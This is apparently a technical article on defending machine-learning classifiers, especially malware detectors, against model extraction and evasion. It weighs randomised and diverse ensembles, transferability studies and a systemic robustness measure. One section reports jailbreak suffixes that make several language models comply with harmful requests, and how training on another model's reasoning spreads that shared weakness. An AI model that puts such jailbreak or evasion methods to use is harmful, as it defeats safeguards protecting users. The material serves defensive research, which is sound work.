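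The classifiers agree on most inputs and disagree near the boundary. For example, if there are two features and the boundary is a line through the origin whose angle varies by up to 10 degrees either way, only 11% of directions from the origin give an answer that depends on which classifier is drawn. Efficient extraction attacks use active learning, which means they choose each query based on earlier answers. They submit most of their queries close to the boundary, where the answers are most informative.

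Alabdulmohsin and colleagues attacked their system with existing active learning methods on 15 datasets. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the copied weights typically had ten times as much error as weights copied from a single fixed classifier, with no notable loss of accuracy for honest users. Adding independent noise to a fixed classifier's answers gave less protection.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues confirmed that newer active learning methods failed too. On the inputs these methods chose, the service's answers were wrong about half the time, so voting didn't help. They then designed an adaptive attack that is simpler than the ones it replaced. It submits *m* random inputs *x*<sub>*i*</sub> of length 1, records the labels *y*<sub>*i*</sub> (+1 or −1), and computes

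*v* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *y*<sub>*i*</sub> *x*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Inputs labelled positive pull *v* towards the positive side of the boundary, and inputs labelled negative push it the same way. Random errors near the boundary largely cancel out, so *v* points in nearly the same direction as the mean classifier's weights. The attacker only has to guess an upper limit for how much the classifiers vary, and the algorithm reports when the guess is wrong.

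With at most 10,000 queries, the distance between the copied weights and the real ones, both scaled to length 1, fell to about 0.1. On inputs spread evenly in all directions, such a copy disagrees with the mean classifier about 3% of the time. Reducing the distance to 0.001 took about 10 million queries. The defence makes a near-exact copy expensive, but a useful one costs about a dollar at the Amazon price.

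The system keeps its accuracy only because it answers most ordinary inputs consistently, and those answers are enough to train a copy. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* that randomised ensembles in general leak enough information for an attacker to craft inputs that the defender can't tell from harmless ones, which makes the attack harder to detect and recover from.

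### Models that disagree on unusual inputs

Many attackers don't have data like the target's training data, so they submit whatever they can find. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, trained five models to agree on ordinary images and disagree on unusual ones. Their training minimises

(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*), *y*) + λ log Σ<sub>pairs</sub> exp( cos(*f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*u*), *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*u*)) ).

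The first term is the average loss of the *N* models on ordinary images *x* with correct class *y*. The second is large if any two models give similar scores to an unusual image *u*, which comes from an unrelated collection. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

A secret function then picks which model answers each query. An ordinary hash would let an attacker reach a different model by changing a single pixel, so Kariyappa and colleagues used a small neural network trained on an unrelated, secret task. The network's output rarely changes when someone rotates an image or adjusts the colours.

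The tests of the defence used KnockoffNets, an attack that queries the model with images from a related public collection, with up to 50,000 queries. They also included an adaptive version that submits five altered copies of each image and averages the answers, to try to reach several models. The table shows the accuracy of the attacker's copy of the model.

| Images | No defence | Five ordinary models | Five models trained to disagree | The same, with the adaptive attack |
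|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90.18% | 88.04% | 51.34% | 72.00% |
| Clothes | 34.76% | 30.11% | 15.28% | 15.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.39% | 84.25% | 68.50% | 63.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.04% | 50.44% | 41.16% | 50.98% |
| Flowers | 69.85% | 54.78% | 30.15% | 54.78% |

Spreading queries over five ordinary models made little difference except on flower images. Training the models to disagree helped much more, but on CIFAR-100 the adaptive attack regained more than four fifths of the lost accuracy by using five times as many queries. The adaptive attack gained nothing on clothing images or CIFAR-10. Most altered images still went to the same model as the original, so an attacker who worked out the secret function could probably do better.

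The defence was also much less effective against an attacker who started with a few real examples and altered them, which malware writers could do because they have plenty of real malware. On clothes, this attack reached 73.28% without the defence and 72.34% with it, both far above anything KnockoffNets achieved.

Honest users lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on ordinary test images. The company would have to train and store five models, but each query uses only one. The secret function adds about 2.5% more computation per query.

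Training models to disagree on unusual inputs would do more harm in a malware classifier. New malware is often unlike anything in the training data, and so is software that a customer wrote in-house, so some of these files would get an arbitrary verdict. The models also have little room to disagree when there are only two classes, because at least three of any five models must give a file the same verdict.

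*D-ADD* (2025) tested the method again as a baseline and reports that its own defence lowers copies' accuracy further.

### Training against a simulated copy

Defences that treat the attacker's queries as unusual fail when the attacker has realistic data. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, dropped that assumption. They train a replacement *d* for the original model *f* while a simulated attacker trains a copy *s* on the replacement's answers. The objective is

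min<sub>*d*</sub> max<sub>*s*</sub> [ E<sub>*x*</sub> *L*(*f*(*x*), *d*(*x*)) − λ E<sub>*x′*</sub> *L*(*s*(*x′*), *d*(*x′*)) ].

The first term keeps the replacement close to the original on training images *x*. The second rewards it for answering differently from the copy on *x′*, training images that the program has cropped, distorted or recoloured to stand in for the attacker's queries. The copy takes a few training steps to imitate the replacement, then the replacement takes one step to move its answers away from the copy's, and this repeats.

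Cheng and colleagues trained three replacements with different architectures and averaged their scores for every query. The same input therefore always gets the same answer, leaving no randomness for an attacker to average out.

They tested three kinds of attack. Two use images created by a generator. In one of these, the attacker sees the model's full scores, and in the other, developed by Sanyal and colleagues, only its labels. The third is KnockoffNets. The table gives the copy's accuracy. For the two attacks with generated images, the copy is a ResNet-18.

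| Attack | CIFAR-10: undefended → MISLEADER | CIFAR-100: undefended → MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|
| Invented images, full scores | 87.36% → 40.70% | 58.72% → 15.28% |
| Invented images, labels only | 84.67% → 71.04% | 72.57% → 55.82% |
| KnockoffNets | 85.39% → 54.85% | 53.04% → 28.76% |

An attacker who receives scores can ignore them and use only the labels, so a fair test compares the best attack with and without the defence. On that comparison, the defence lowers the attacker's result from 87.36% to 71.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.57% to 55.82% on CIFAR-100. These are drops of 16 to 17 points, compared with the 47-point drop for CIFAR-10 in the first row. The label-only attack also used fewer queries, though it still needed 8 million for CIFAR-10 and 10 million for CIFAR-100.

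Cheng and colleagues report that copies made with KnockoffNets are less accurate against their defence than against the earlier one, which uses five models trained to disagree. Their figures for the earlier defence and for the undefended model match those of Kariyappa and colleagues to two decimal places. They probably reused the older results, so the two defences may not have been tested under the same conditions.

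Accuracy for honest users rose slightly, from 94.91% to 95.46% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.71% to 78.15% on CIFAR-100, because averaging several models tends to give more accurate results. Dai and Dong nevertheless list MISLEADER, which Dong also worked on, among defences that typically make a service worse for legitimate users. Accuracy may not reflect every drawback, since the training also changes the scores, which some customers use. Each query also has to run through three models instead of one.

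None of the attacks was designed to beat MISLEADER, and Cheng and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. Their theorems don't guarantee protection either, since that would require a lower limit on the copy's error. One theorem bounds how far results on a finite training set can differ from results on the whole distribution. Another sets an upper limit on how much worse a copy trained on invented images can do on real ones.

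### Whether the copy needs the same architecture

An attacker who doesn't know the architecture of the company's model may still be able to copy its behavior. Recovering the exact weights depends on knowing the architecture, but a surrogate only has to give similar answers, and quite different models can do that. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention an attack in which a deep neural network learned to imitate a linear classifier.

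The table compares copies of undefended image classifiers. The ResNets belong to one family of networks, while VGG, MobileNet and DenseNet are built differently. The first row comes from Wang and colleagues, and the others from Cheng and colleagues.

| Target and attack | Copy from the same family | Copies from other families |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100, realistic images | 61.0% (ResNet-110), 59.7% (ResNet-56) | 60.1% (VGG-16) |
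| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10, invented images, scores | 87.36% (ResNet-18) | 75.23% (MobileNetV2), 73.89% (DenseNet-121) |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10, invented images, labels | 84.67% (ResNet-18) | 79.28% (MobileNetV2), 68.87% (DenseNet-121) |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100, invented images, scores | 58.72% (ResNet-18) | 28.36% (MobileNetV2), 27.28% (DenseNet-121) |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100, invented images, labels | 72.57% (ResNet-18) | 62.71% (MobileNetV2), 63.58% (DenseNet-121) |

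With realistic images, a mismatch in architecture lowered the copy's score by about one point. With invented images, it lowered the score by between 5 and 31 points. Part of this may be because some networks learn the task less well whatever they copy. But when Cheng and colleagues defended one network at a time, a copy did best if it had the same architecture as its target, so the match itself seems to matter. It probably matters less with realistic images because a copy trained on them learns directly how to classify the inputs it will receive later. A copy trained on invented images has to extrapolate, and networks with different architectures extrapolate differently.

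An attacker with realistic data can also make up for not knowing the architecture. After recording the service's answers once, they can train ten kinds of model on them, test each on answers they held back, and keep the best without making another query. This doesn't work as well for attacks that use generated images, because they usually rely on the copy to choose the next query, so each new architecture needs its own queries. A larger network doesn't always make a better copy. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave the attacker a larger network, the copy's accuracy against their defence changed by less than 3 points on four of the five image collections and fell by 20 points on the fifth, which contained flowers.

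### Copies made for evasion

Kariyappa, Cheng and their colleagues measured how accurately a copy classifies ordinary images. They did not measure transfer, which matters more to a malware author. A defence can lower the copy's accuracy without lowering transfer by as much. In the tests of moving target systems on Android malware, attackers who trained surrogates on the changing answers achieved evasion rates of up to 96%.

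A criminal who has bought a product that chooses among several models has the easier option of running each installed model separately and recording its answers.

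## Measuring shared weaknesses and deciding whether to vary the model

Using different models protects customers only to the extent that the models' weaknesses differ, so the company needs to measure how much those weaknesses overlap before it ships any models.

### Why separately trained models fail together

Two models trained on the same files usually rely on the same features. If text from a popular legitimate program is common in the benign training files and rare in the malicious ones, both models will treat it as a sign that a file is harmless, even if they were trained with different random seeds. Similar architectures, similar training methods and labels from a common source increase the overlap.

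For linear models, the overlap comes down to an angle. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, consider an attacker who moves an input by an ℓ₂ distance η in the direction that most damages a model with weights *v*. For another model, with weights *w*, the margin *m* becomes

*m* − η ‖*w*‖ cos(*w*, *v*).

Suppose both sets of weights have length 1, both models give a malicious file a margin of 1, and the attacker moves the file by 1.2 directly against the first model's weights. If the angle between the weights is 25 degrees, the second model's margin falls by 1.09 and the file gets past both. At 60 degrees it falls by only 0.6, so the second model still flags the file. But a malware author with no fixed limit on changes can move the file by 2.1, which gets it past the second model too. The attack on the first model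 fails to lower the second model's margin only if the angle is 90 degrees or more.

### How often attacks transfer

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They mostly prepared adversarial examples on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tried them on other networks without first querying them. The table shows the share of 1,000 altered images that those other networks misclassified. The basic attack is an iterative gradient attack with momentum, and the strongest, OPS, also uses many random variations of the image.

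| Target | Basic attack, prepared on ResNet-50 | Strongest attack, prepared on ResNet-50 | Basic attack, prepared on four convolutional networks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three other convolutional networks | 37.4–57.9% | 98.6–98.8% | Attacked directly |
| Four vision transformers | 14.5–28.1% | 90.6–97.1% | 32.2–67.5% |
| One adversarially trained network | 40.6% | 60.9% | 43.4% |

Using a different family of networks gave real protection against the basic attack but almost none against the strongest. The same was true in the other direction. One attack prepared on a transformer fooled the other three transformers 81–93% of the time and the four convolutional networks 77–91% of the time. A company that measures transfer with a basic attack will therefore overestimate how different its models are.

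The adversarially trained network held up best against OPS. Even the weakest attacks scored about 40% against it, so most of that 40% is probably mistakes the network makes without any attack. Another attack, which first fine-tunes the surrogate, reached 70.8%.

The perturbation budget was 16/255, four times the usual budget for ImageNet, and a smaller one would lower all these rates. An attack also succeeded if it produced any wrong class. That is easier than forcing a particular class when there are 1,000, but the two goals are the same when the only classes are "malicious" and "benign".

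Mixing model types also failed to protect a network intrusion detector. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) combined neural networks and decision trees into one detector and attacked it with HopSkipJumpAttack, which needs only the detector's predicted labels. The attack got past the combination 96.6% of the time, compared with 97.7% for a single gradient-boosted tree model, 68–78% for a single neural network and 39.8% for logistic regression. In the same study, adversarial training made detectors for several kinds of security data harder to fool and barely changed their detection rate on unaltered data.

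### Training methods meant to reduce transfer

Researchers have tried to train the members of an ensemble so that they don't share weaknesses. Four methods appear in most comparisons:

- ADP (adaptive diversity promoting) makes the models disagree about which wrong classes are most likely. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) presents it as an addition to hardening each network.
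- GAL (gradient alignment loss) reduces the overlap between the directions in which an attacker can fool the models.
- DVERGE looks for the fragile features that each model depends on and trains the models to depend on different ones.
- TRS (transferability reduced smooth) pushes the models' gradients apart and also makes the models smoother, so that their gradients change less from one input to the next.

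ADP is a poor fit for malware detection because it measures disagreement between models only over the incorrect classes, and a classifier with two classes has only one.

The smoothness in TRS deals with a problem that Abdelnabi and Fritz also met, when training three models to have different gradient directions hardly reduced transfer. A gradient describes the model at one point. If it turns sharply a short distance away, two models can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have nearly the same decision boundary. *TRS* (2021) proves a lower limit on the transfer rate that has roughly the form

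*C* − *k* √(1 − *S*),

where *S* is the smallest similarity between the two models' gradients and *C* and *k* are positive constants. It also proves an upper limit, which guarantees low transfer if the models are smooth and their gradients are perpendicular.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, found that smoothing models by limiting how fast their outputs can change makes each one more robust but lets attacks transfer more easily between them. To reduce this transfer, his method LOTOS trains corresponding layers of any two models to respond most strongly to different directions.

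None of the four methods has stopped an attacker who knows all the models. Tramèr and colleagues examined ADP, which had a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at a very small budget of 0.01. They suspected that the attacks had stopped too early, because the attacks took only ten steps and ADP appeared to beat a leading adversarially trained model at a budget of 0.02. When *DVERGE* (2020) tested ADP ensembles at the 0.01 budget, a set of three had an accuracy of 9.3%. At 0.02, a set of eight did better against white-box attacks than against black-box ones, which is a sign of gradient masking. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) suggests also testing ADP with examples prepared on a surrogate, which should fail if ADP really prevents transfer.

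The first two columns of results below come from DVERGE's white-box tests of three models. The last column comes from Li and colleagues, who added adversarial training to every method.

| Method | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.03 | With adversarial training, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.3% | 0% | 36.05% |
| GAL | 9.3% | 0% | 34.70% |
| DVERGE | 37.4% | 2.2% | 44.27% |
| TRS | – | – | 39.06% |

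DVERGE with adversarial training did about as well as the single PGD-trained model from 2017, which scored 44.04%, although the two used different networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag's ARC attack defeated randomised ensembles of DVERGE, ADP and TRS models. Attacks on one member seldom fooled the others, but no member was robust by itself.

Tramèr and colleagues also broke an ensemble in which each network learned a different grouping of the classes, an idea close to the secret groupings of Shi and colleagues. The attack cut the ensemble's accuracy from the reported 57% to under 5%. In the original tests, the ensemble had kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. That budget is large enough to turn any image plain grey, so the result was another sign of gradient masking.

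### Counting the inputs an attacker needs

A transfer rate describes one input prepared on one model. A criminal who faces ten models can send each target several files, and it's enough if one gets through. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure for this situation. For a pool of *M* models and one original input, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) at coverage 1 − δ is

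SAR<sub>1−δ</sub> = *k* / *M*,

where *k* is the smallest number of distinct altered inputs that together defeat at least a share 1 − δ of the pool. A model counts as defeated if any of the inputs fools it. If no set of inputs reaches the required share, the value is 1.

Suppose one altered file gets past six of ten models and a second gets past three more, while no single file gets past nine. Reaching 90% coverage takes two files, so the value is 2/10, or 0.2. At 60% coverage it is 0.1, because the first file is enough. At 100% it is 0.3 if a third file gets past the last model, and 1 if nothing does. If each model needed its own file, the value at 90% would be 0.9, even though an attacker with a copy of each model could defeat all ten.

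SAR depends on the size of the pool. A value of 0.2 means two files for ten models but four for 20, so the company should also report *k*. It should also report how often attacks succeed on each model, since SAR can be high either because the models' weaknesses differ or because some models are hard to fool.

Finding the smallest set of inputs is impractical for large pools, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a greedy search. It looks for one input that fools as many models as possible, removes those models, and repeats on the rest. This can take more inputs than necessary. For example, one input might fool models 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, another models 1 to 5, and a third models 6 to 10. The search would start with the first input and then need both of the others, although the second and third together fool all ten models.

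The search therefore gives an upper limit on SAR. A weak attack raises that limit further. The researchers prove that the search uses at most 1 + ln(τ)/α times the minimum number of inputs, where τ is the number of models to defeat and α is how close the attack comes to the best possible one at each step. For nine models and a perfect attack, that is 3.2 times the minimum. Nobody can observe α in practice, so the formula doesn't certify a result.

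They tried the measure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with three pools of 20 classifiers:

| Pool | What differs between models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | Random starting weights | 98.0% |
| Medium diversity | Also the selection and alteration of training images, and other training settings | 98.3% |
| High diversity | Also the architecture, including several convolutional networks | 99.2% |

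At a budget of 0.05, the high-diversity pool had a much higher SAR than the other two pools, and its SAR stayed higher as the budget grew. Some of this difference may come from better individual models, because the convolutional networks were probably harder to fool to begin with. The result still suggests that, for the malware company, retraining one architecture with new random seeds is the least promising way to get models with different weaknesses.

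### A common teacher makes weaknesses spread

In another MNIST experiment, the researchers trained a separate network, used it to label 240,000 other images of digits, and trained the 20 high-diversity models further on those labels. Attackers then needed far fewer inputs to defeat 85% of the pool. The success rate of attacks on individual models barely changed, so testing the models one at a time would have missed the problem.

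They found a similar effect in language models they trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and then of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The inputs were harmful requests with an added string of text meant to make a model comply. The table shows the average number of strings the search needed to make every model comply.

| Pool | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1 | After further training on Opus 4.6 |
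|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

The drop ranges from 6% to 44% per step. Training on another model's reasoning can also weaken a model's refusals in general, which would lower the count without creating any new shared weakness. In a pool of ten smaller models, SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0% while individual robustness fell by 5.3%, so general weakening may explain part of the drop but probably not all of it.

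The malware company could accidentally give all its candidate models a common teacher by training them on new files labeled by its best existing classifier, or by taking every label from one outside antivirus engine. Using several sources of labels would help avoid this and would also help defend against poisoning.

### Keeping spare models in reserve

Varied models are also useful as replacements. Hsu and colleagues study the Rashomon set, the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Most companies produce many such models while trying out settings, then throw away all but one. If attackers found a way past the model in use, a company that had kept the others could switch to one immediately instead of waiting for retraining.

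The switch helps only if the two models disagree on the altered files. Hsu and colleagues show that the models' error rates on those files can't differ by more than the share of files on which the models disagree. If the old model misses 80% of the altered malware and the replacement disagrees with it on 5% of those files, the replacement still misses at least 75%. Disagreement on ordinary files is only a rough guide to disagreement on altered ones, so the company should keep the altered files from every known attack and run them through the spare models before choosing one.

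Hsu and colleagues tested the idea on small decision trees. They altered inputs to fool the most accurate tree and gave them to the other trees. On average, trees that disagreed more with the most accurate one on ordinary data did better on the altered inputs. This test favours the other trees, because the attack was aimed at the most accurate one. In an appendix, they report that switching can still work against attacks on several trees at once.

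Every model the company reveals also reveals information about its training data. In a second experiment, the researchers trained trees on 100 records and gave a reconstruction program up to 200 of the trees. The program recovered the records more accurately when it had more trees, and when the trees differed more from one another. When the researchers plotted accuracy under attack against reconstruction error, the slope was about −2 for COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, and about −1 for FICO, a credit dataset. COMPAS therefore gained about twice as much robustness for the same loss of privacy.

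They advise keeping a diverse set of models inside the organisation and disclosing few of them. They distinguish this kind of leakage from membership privacy, which concerns whether an attacker can tell that a particular record was in the training data. Disclosing more models can reveal the general pattern of the data without revealing whether a particular record was in it.

A classifier trained on millions of files should leak far less about each one than a tree trained on 100 records. The company doesn't need to keep most of its malware samples secret, because they came from public sharing platforms. Customers' programs and documents are more sensitive, so the company should not use one customer's private files to train models it ships to others.

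An attacker also can't test attacks on a spare model until the company deploys it. After that, attackers can defeat the spare too, as tests of moving target systems showed, so keeping one only gives the company time to retrain.

### Deciding for the malware classifier

The company can decide whether to vary its model by running a test that compares varied models with the two obvious alternatives. Before the test, it should write down how many copies a criminal could afford to buy, the highest acceptable false positive rate, and the result that would make it drop the idea.

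1. Build the candidates. The company trains perhaps four models that differ in architecture, training files and features, with adversarial training for each. It drops any that are clearly less accurate than the rest.
2. Build the alternatives. One is a single adversarially trained model that gets as much training computation as all four candidates together. The other is a fixed vote over the four candidates. The total running time per file should also be equal, so the vote may need smaller networks.
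3. Set the thresholds. Every candidate and both alternatives must have the same false positive rate on the same benign files, including ordinary business software. The company should do this before any attack, because a model that flags too much will look robust.
4. Fill in a transfer table. Testers alter malicious files to get past each candidate, continue until it confidently classifies them as benign, check that the files still work, and run them through the other candidates.
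5. Attack the candidates jointly. The testers look for changes that get past two, three and then all four, and record how many different files they need to get past most of the pool.
6. Attack the alternatives equally hard, with full knowledge of each and the same amount of effort.

Suppose the fourth and fifth steps give the following invented results, as the share of malicious files that get past each model after alteration:

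| The criminal has copies of | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 51% | 33% | 30% | 44.5% |
| B | 49% | 62% | 31% | 34% | 44% |
| C | 32% | 30% | 66% | 48% | 44% |
| D | 29% | 33% | 50% | 64% | 44% |
| A and C | 61% | 50% | 62% | 47% | 55% |
| All four | 58% | 57% | 60% | 57% | 58% |

A and B share many weaknesses, as do C and D, so the company has closer to two models than four. If it assigns them to customers at random in equal numbers, a criminal with one copy gets an altered file past about 44% of installations on average. A second copy of the right kind raises this to 55%. The criminal could also send every customer two files, one prepared on A and one on C. The more successful of the two gets past A, B, C and D 64%, 51%, 66% and 48% of the time respectively, so at least 57% of attacks would succeed overall.

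Suppose also that altered files get past the single model 52% of the time and past the fixed vote 49% of the time. Both figures are for a criminal who has a copy of everything, so buying more licences doesn't raise them. Varied models are the best choice if the criminal has only one copy, but they become the worst once he has two. If a second licence is cheap, the company should use the fixed vote.

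To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as that between 44% and 52%, the company would need about 600 malicious files for each option, from many different malware families. If the differences are within the margin of error, it should choose the option that is cheapest to support, which will rarely be the varied models.

The company should rule out varying the model if any of these results holds up when a second team repeats the attack:

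- For most malicious files, a single altered version gets past nearly all the candidates.
- With as many copies as a criminal could cheaply buy, the criminal gets at least as much malware past the varied models as past the better of the two alternatives.
- The candidates can't all stay within the false positive limit without missing clearly more unaltered malware than the single model does.

If the company varies the model, it should repeat the joint attack whenever it retrains the pool, because models trained on the same new files may share a new weakness.
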